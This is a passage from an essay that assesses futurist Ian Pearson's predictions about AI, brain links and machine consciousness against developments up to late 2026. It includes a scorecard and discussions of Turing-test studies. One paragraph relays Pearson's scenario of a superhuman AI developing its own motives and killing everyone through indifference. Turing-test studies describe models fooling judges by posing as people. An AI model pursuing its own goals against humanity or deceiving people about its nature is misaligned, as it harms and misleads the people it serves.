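The essay therefore ends with people merging with machines, as Kurzweil's account does. Pearson's later dates for mind copying and a deep brain link, between about 2045 and 2050, are also close to Kurzweil's 2045 date for the singularity. They disagreed much more about when machines would match people, which Pearson expected by 2015 and Kurzweil by 2029.

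Pearson was still using his names for the future species in a 2018 interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *'Nano Tech Inside Human Brain Can Make it Billion Times Smarter'*. He said people might have to upgrade to "homo-machinas" because unenhanced humans could not compete. The link might work, he said, through tiny devices inside the brain that would connect to every synapse, the junction between two neurons, and build an external replica that ran millions or billions of times better. The owner would experience this as a rise in their own IQ.

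The comparison with Kurzweil comes from others, as Pearson is not known to have commented on Kurzweil or on the word "singularity". In Futurism's *A Renowned Futurist Says We Should Merge With AI to Protect Humanity*, which covered Pearson's appearance in Dubai in 2018, the reporter mentioned Kurzweil, while Pearson cited the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In 2002 a reader, Hixson, titled a mailing-list post about Pearson "Singularity by 2010?".

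### The 2002 debate and the danger of early arrival

The remarks that Hixson quoted almost certainly came from a public debate on new technology that Greenpeace and *New Scientist* held in May 2002. The web address in his post refers to the third debate in a series, and Greenpeace (2002) lists Pearson as one of that debate's speakers. Greenpeace also warned that poor sound had spoiled parts of the transcript, which supports Finney's suspicion of an error. But the figure of 50,000 million appears twice in the quoted passage, so Pearson probably did say it.

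Whatever the right figure is, the passage does not predict a singularity in 2010. It gives a target date for one machine and does not mention a merger or machines designing their successors. Pearson's main point was about danger. He said the only unrealistic part of the film *The Terminator*, in which people fight intelligent machines, was that the people win.

Pearson explained the danger more fully to Sputnik in 2018. He said people would build AI for good purposes, but once it became conscious and vastly superhuman it might develop motives of its own. Without hating anyone, it might run an advanced physics experiment that happened to kill everybody, because people seemed irrelevant to it. Sputnik's introduction also describes robots testing new viruses on people, but Pearson does not mention this in the interview. Kurzweil was far more relaxed, telling Science Friday that developers put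 more effort into avoiding problems than into creating new systems. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, criticised Kurzweil's book for neglecting such dilemmas.

Pearson's remedy was to have the brain link ready first. Kharpal reported from Dubai in *AI will be ‘billions of times’ smarter than humans* that Pearson wanted people to have "the same IQ" as the computer and then to keep the computer from getting "way ahead". Elsewhere, he estimated that strong AI would be relatively safe only from about 2040 to 2045, roughly when he expected the link. As his date for the link moved to the 2040s, the period when machines might outclass unaided people grew from a few years to two decades or more, which may be why he came to see it as a threat.

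A link would not necessarily make people safe. It would make them more capable without improving the AI's motives, and it might give a hostile AI direct access to their brains. Pearson's essay predicts that linked people would soon do most of their thinking in the machine, and it is unclear how much control the human part would then keep.

His plan also requires every developer to wait until 2040, but he considered a ban unworkable, and a delay would be unenforceable for the same reasons. His other views suggest what those reasons were. At the 2002 debate he warned that technologies able to cause human extinction would become cheap enough for an unhappy teenager to work with, and no government can inspect every teenager's computer. In the mid-1990s essay he expected fully automated companies to beat those that employed people, so a company that obeyed a ban would risk being ruined by one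 that ignored it. He did call in 2005 for "a complete global debate" on whether to build machines as smart as people, and in 2009 he thought regulation might delay them.

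## How the forecasts compare with AI since 2020

Pearson was right about the direction of AI but wrong about most of the dates. Of twelve forecasts assessed as of early December 2026, one came true on time, four came true late, and five are past their dates and still have not come true. One is not yet due, and the forecast of a conscious machine cannot be scored.

### What AI could do in 2015, 2020 and 2025

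In 2015 the best AI programs each did one kind of task. DeepMind had one program that learned to play dozens of Atari video games from the picture on the screen and another, AlphaGo, that beat the European Go champion five games to nil in October, but neither could hold a conversation.

Pearson had expected machines to match people overall by the end of 2020. By then, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs on almost any subject and attempt a new task after a few examples, but it invented facts and failed at long arithmetic. DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurement, but it could do nothing else.

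By 2025 a single model could converse, write working programs and solve hard mathematics. In July, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Models were less reliable on longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in August that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a little over two hours.

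### The scorecard

A forecast counts as *met on time* if the event happened by the end of the year or range given, and as *met late* if it happened afterwards. It is *not met* if the date has passed and the event hasn't happened, *not yet due* if the date is in the future, and *not testable* if no agreed observation could settle it. Where a forecast's scope is unclear, the table uses the reading more favourable to Pearson. Many entries come from the BT timeline, so they are partly other people's work. Where Neild and Pearson changed a date in the 2005 edition, the table lists the new date after the old one.

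| Forecast | Date given | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers surpass human intelligence | Around 2015 | Not met | No machine beats the best people across all mental work |
| Machines match human intelligence overall, with a few exceptions | Before 2020 | Met late | Defensible by 2026, if an average is enough |
| AI passes a GCSE | 2010; then 2008–2012 | Met late | GPT-4 passed comparable exams in 2023 |
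| 95% of people cannot tell chatbots from people | 2005; then 2006–2010 | Met late | 2025, in short chats with a model playing a character |
| Machines write most software | 2011; then 2013–2017 | Met late | True of leading laboratories by 2026; no worldwide count |
| Machines produce most new knowledge, some of it beyond people | 2020 | Not met | Major proofs in 2026, but not most knowledge |
| AI wins a Nobel Prize | 2018; then 2020s | Not met | The first date passed; the second has three years left |
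| An electronic life form gets basic rights | 2020; then 2016–2020 | Not met | No legal system gives software enforceable rights of its own |
| Robots do general housework | 2015; then 2013–2017 | Not met | Robots for single chores only, or with human help |
| Cars drive themselves fully | 2016–2020 | Met on time | Public driverless taxis in part of Phoenix, October 2020 |
| Full direct brain link | 2030; then 2020s | Not yet due | Implants reach a tiny share of neurons |
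| Conscious machine | "Possible" by 2020; feasible by 2025 | Not testable | No agreed test |

The verdict on matching people overall is the most generous in the table because it uses the looser standard from Pearson's 2000 paper. Under the strict definition of human-level AI, the verdict would be "not met".

### Conversation

The 95% forecast is about whether people can tell the difference, so the closest evidence comes from Turing tests. In 2010, when the revised range ended, no chatbot came near it. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that judges still took GPT-3.5 for a person in only 20% of games, no better than the 22% for ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. The best version of GPT-4 reached 49.7%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a controlled study, reported 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for real people.

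*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used a harder version of the test, in which each judge chatted with a person and a machine at once for five minutes and then decided which was the person. Judges who guessed would pick the machine 50% of the time. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture well, and 36% of the time when it wasn't given that character.

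Even with longer, fifteen-minute chats, judges in a replication chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*).

None of these figures directly measures the share of people who can tell the machine from a human. If 5% of people always spotted the machine and the other 95% guessed, judges would be right 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 52.5% of the time. The actual judges were right only 41% of the time against GPT-5. That average could still include a few skilled judges among many who were badly fooled. But Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) note in *Inverse Turing Bench* that the 2025 study found no consistent link between accuracy and age, knowledge of language models or use of chatbots, so no obvious group of experts stood out.

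Giving a machine a character makes it harder to identify. Hager and colleagues reused 557 pairs of conversations from that study, in which the original judges had been right 68.5% of the time against machines with no character and 39.9% against those with one. People can also still tell GPT-5's ordinary prose from a person's better than by guessing. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of written answers about short stories, one by a person and one by a model. On a scale where zero means guessing, the judges scored 1.10 to 1.36 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 to 0.77 against GPT-5, depending on whether they had to find the human answer or the machine's.

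The forecast came true about fifteen years after the revised range ended, in short chats with a model instructed to act like a particular kind of person. The timeline also wrongly put convincing conversation before a school examination. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. That skill has little to do with the intelligence whose arrival Pearson was trying to predict.

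### Software, new knowledge and the Nobel Prize

Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, Decrypt, October 2026), but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The BT entry was about who writes software, and by that measure DeepMind had met it, nine years after the revised range ended. If "written by machine" means without human supervision, the forecast had not been met. The share of code written by AI may also be far lower at an average bank or hospital than at a leading AI laboratory.

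Pearson's forecast about knowledge looks much better now than it did in 2020. OpenAI (October 2026) reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. The theorem means that no method can compute the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers, with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the grid's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026) called it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year" in *VP ≠ VNP*.

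These results are superhuman in the sense that experts had tried for decades and failed. But machines do not produce most new knowledge, much of which comes from experiments, surveys and fieldwork. Pearson was closer in expecting people to accept knowledge they did not understand. OpenAI's models found the local smoothing proof on 18 October, and by the next day it was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A mathematician can therefore be sure that a theorem is true before knowing why. But mathematicians can then study the proof, whereas Pearson was describing knowledge that would remain beyond human understanding.

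The Nobel forecast is the easiest to score but the least informative. The Nobel committees give the science prizes only to people, so an AI could deserve one for years without winning. In 2024, half the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI that predicts protein structures, and the other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer. That prize doesn't show that Pearson was nearly right about 2018, since AlphaFold could not choose its own research problem or explain why the problem mattered.

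### Rights, robots and brain links

The closest thing to rights for electronic life came in October 2017, when Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a talking robot. The announcement was a publicity event, and no court has enforced any right on the robot's behalf. Idaho (in 2022) and Utah (in 2024) have since passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

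The timeline's housework robot had to "fetch, carry, clean & tidy, organise". In 2017, the last year of the forecast range, household robots mostly vacuumed floors or mowed lawns. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. The company planned to have human operators guide it remotely through chores it had not learned, so NEO did not yet meet the timeline's description.

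The brain link that Pearson forecast by 2030 is still far off. The American company Neuralink put its first implant in a person in January 2024. The implant has 1,024 electrodes, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or some 84 million for each electrode. It reads signals from the part of the brain that plans movement, which lets paralysed people move a cursor by thought, but it does not send thoughts or knowledge back to the brain.

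Pearson had already given up the timeline's date by 2010. In *The Future is 30 Years Away*, a blog post from that April, he wrote that full links would not exist before 2040 or be common until the 2050s or 2060s (Pearson, 2010). He also put "conscious machines" several decades away, although ten months earlier he had written in Times Higher Education that they could exist as early as 2020. The two statements are consistent only if 2020 was his earliest possible date and he expected them much later. That is good evidence for reading "possible" literally in his 2009 essay, and it makes the optimism of his 2016 interview harder to explain.

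### Why nobody can score machine consciousness

Scientists usually find out whether people are conscious of something by asking them. That method fails with a language model, because its training text is full of people describing their experiences, and it can produce similar descriptions whether or not it has experiences. Its reports about itself are also unreliable where researchers can check them. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-5 which features of a text had guided its judgements, the features it named only partly matched those that predicted its choices.

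Theories of consciousness do not settle whether a machine is conscious, because they imply different answers for the same machine. According to global workspace theory, a system is conscious when it broadcasts selected information to all its parts, which a computer could do. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the hardware's physical structure, so an ordinary digital computer would have almost none, no matter what program it ran.

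The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that AI is unlikely to become conscious on its present course. He writes that people tend to assume consciousness comes with intelligence because the two occur together in humans. The usual argument for conscious AI also assumes that the right computation is enough to produce consciousness. Seth doubts this because brains, unlike computers, have no clean separation between the program and the material that runs it. He suggests that experience may instead depend on being alive, particularly on the brain's constant work of predicting and regulating the state of its body. If so, simulating a brain would not create experience.

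In *Could a Large Language Model Be Conscious?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers thought that the language models of the time probably were not conscious, because they lacked such things as lasting internal feedback and unified goals, but that engineers might fill these gaps. He suggested it was reasonable to give at least even odds that systems without these gaps would exist within a decade, and even odds that they would be conscious if they did. Together, these odds give at least a one in four chance of conscious systems within a decade.

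Chalmers and Seth disagree about whether consciousness depends on what a mind is made of. Chalmers has long used a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so it would be strange if their experience faded while they went on insisting that it was vivid. Seth replies that such chips may be impossible, because a neuron's signalling is tied to its chemistry and its need to stay alive. No experiment on a chatbot can settle this disagreement. Flat denials that AI is conscious also go beyond the evidence. A commentary in Fortune (2025) argued this against Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, on the ground that nobody understands consciousness even in humans and animals.

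Pearson's own theory rules out digital networks trained by back-propagation. The leading models of 2025 were all of that kind, so by his standard none of them fulfilled his forecast.

### Whether machines are speeding up their own design

Pearson expected machines to design better machines at ever shorter intervals, which requires AI to accelerate progress, not just contribute to it. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its progress as of October 2026, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. The company's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

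By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. He said this in an interview published on 29 November, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026).

Both statements can be true, because a laboratory may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. Progress would then slow without AI, but there would be no explosion. A proper test would compare research with and without AI assistance while holding computing power fixed, and neither the steady index nor the executive's remark makes that comparison. The evidence supports the view that Pearson's feedback loop has started, about a decade later than he expected, but does not yet support the acceleration.

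### Pearson's dates beside current forecasts

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). He means an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, a less demanding standard than superhuman AI. Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human mental abilities within two to three years, according to *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026). Both men work for a company that is trying to build such a system, which gives them inside knowledge and a reason for optimism.

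If Legg's system arrives at the end of 2027, it will come about 32 years after Pearson's mid-1990s essay. Pearson predicted a wait of 20 years, and his forecast was for a machine that surpassed people. That is a respectable error for a forecast made when most homes had no internet connection. He repeated the 2015 date in 2005 and 2006, which is harder to defend because he was then predicting a wait of nine or ten years that turned out to be at least twenty.

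Legg did better when forecasting about as far ahead. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he spread his probabilities for the arrival of human-level AI over a range of years, with 2025 the most likely and an average of 2028. Readers can also use such a spread, unlike a single date, to judge how surprising it is when a year passes without human-level AI. Pearson came closest to today's forecasts in an aside in his 2010 post, where he wrote that AI was "falling behind" and that some of the machines people had imagined in the 1960s were at least 20 years away.

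### The claim of 85% accuracy

In that post he also wrote that in "some areas driven by basic technological progress" an experienced forecaster could get "85-90% of it about right at the ten year horizon". He did not claim that rate for everything he predicted, such as conscious computers.

There is no known scored list of his forecasts, so nobody can check the number. Pearson is not unusual in this. The futurist Andy Hines wrote in *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009) that his colleagues "often lack credible responses to the accuracy question".

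The 2005 timeline allows a rough check of the 85% figure. Its section on artificial intelligence and artificial life has twelve entries for 2011–2015, six to ten years ahead. At that rate, about ten should have come true. They include an AI passing an A level, the exam English pupils sit at eighteen, a synthetic performer becoming the world's highest-earning celebrity, and expert systems surpassing average human learning and logic. None had clearly happened by the end of 2015, and a few, such as "smart jelly babies", are too vague to judge. Other sections were more accurate. The same edition included chips with 10 billion transistors by 2011–2015, and Oracle sold one in 2015. It also included a world population of seven billion by 2008–2012, which was reached in 2011.

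Richard Albright found a similar contrast when he assessed 100 technology forecasts for the year 2000 that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had published in 1967. Open Philanthropy later used his assessment in its own review of long-range forecasting. Albright judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields. An accuracy of about 85% is therefore believable for the hardware and networks Pearson knew from BT, but that figure is little help in judging his dates for AI.

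Pearson's success rate depends as much on which forecasts are checked as on how they are marked. A speakers' agency, Champions Speakers, records that in 2017 he said smartphones would be obsolete by 2025. GWI's *Prediction vs reality* cites him under the heading "Headsets have not replaced smartphones". Critics could pick misses like this one and admirers could pick transistor counts, so a fair marker would have to take every entry in a published edition before looking at the results, as Albright did with Kahn and Wiener's list. Mullins worked on a larger scale, checking at least 400 long-term forecasts and comparing success rates by method, subject and time frame. Clearer Thinking checked 43 dated predictions by Elon Musk and found that only about 16% came true on time.

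Anyone scoring the forecasts would also need to separate what Pearson expected from what he called possible, and to compare him with a simple baseline. Demographers had already projected seven billion people, so Pearson needed no special foresight to repeat their figure. Finally, they would have to decide in advance how late a forecast can be and still count. Luu, who scored old predictions by several futurists, quotes a claim that Kurzweil got 86% of 147 predictions right. That figure counts 115 correct predictions and 12 "essentially correct" ones that were off by a year or two. Without those 12, it is 78%.
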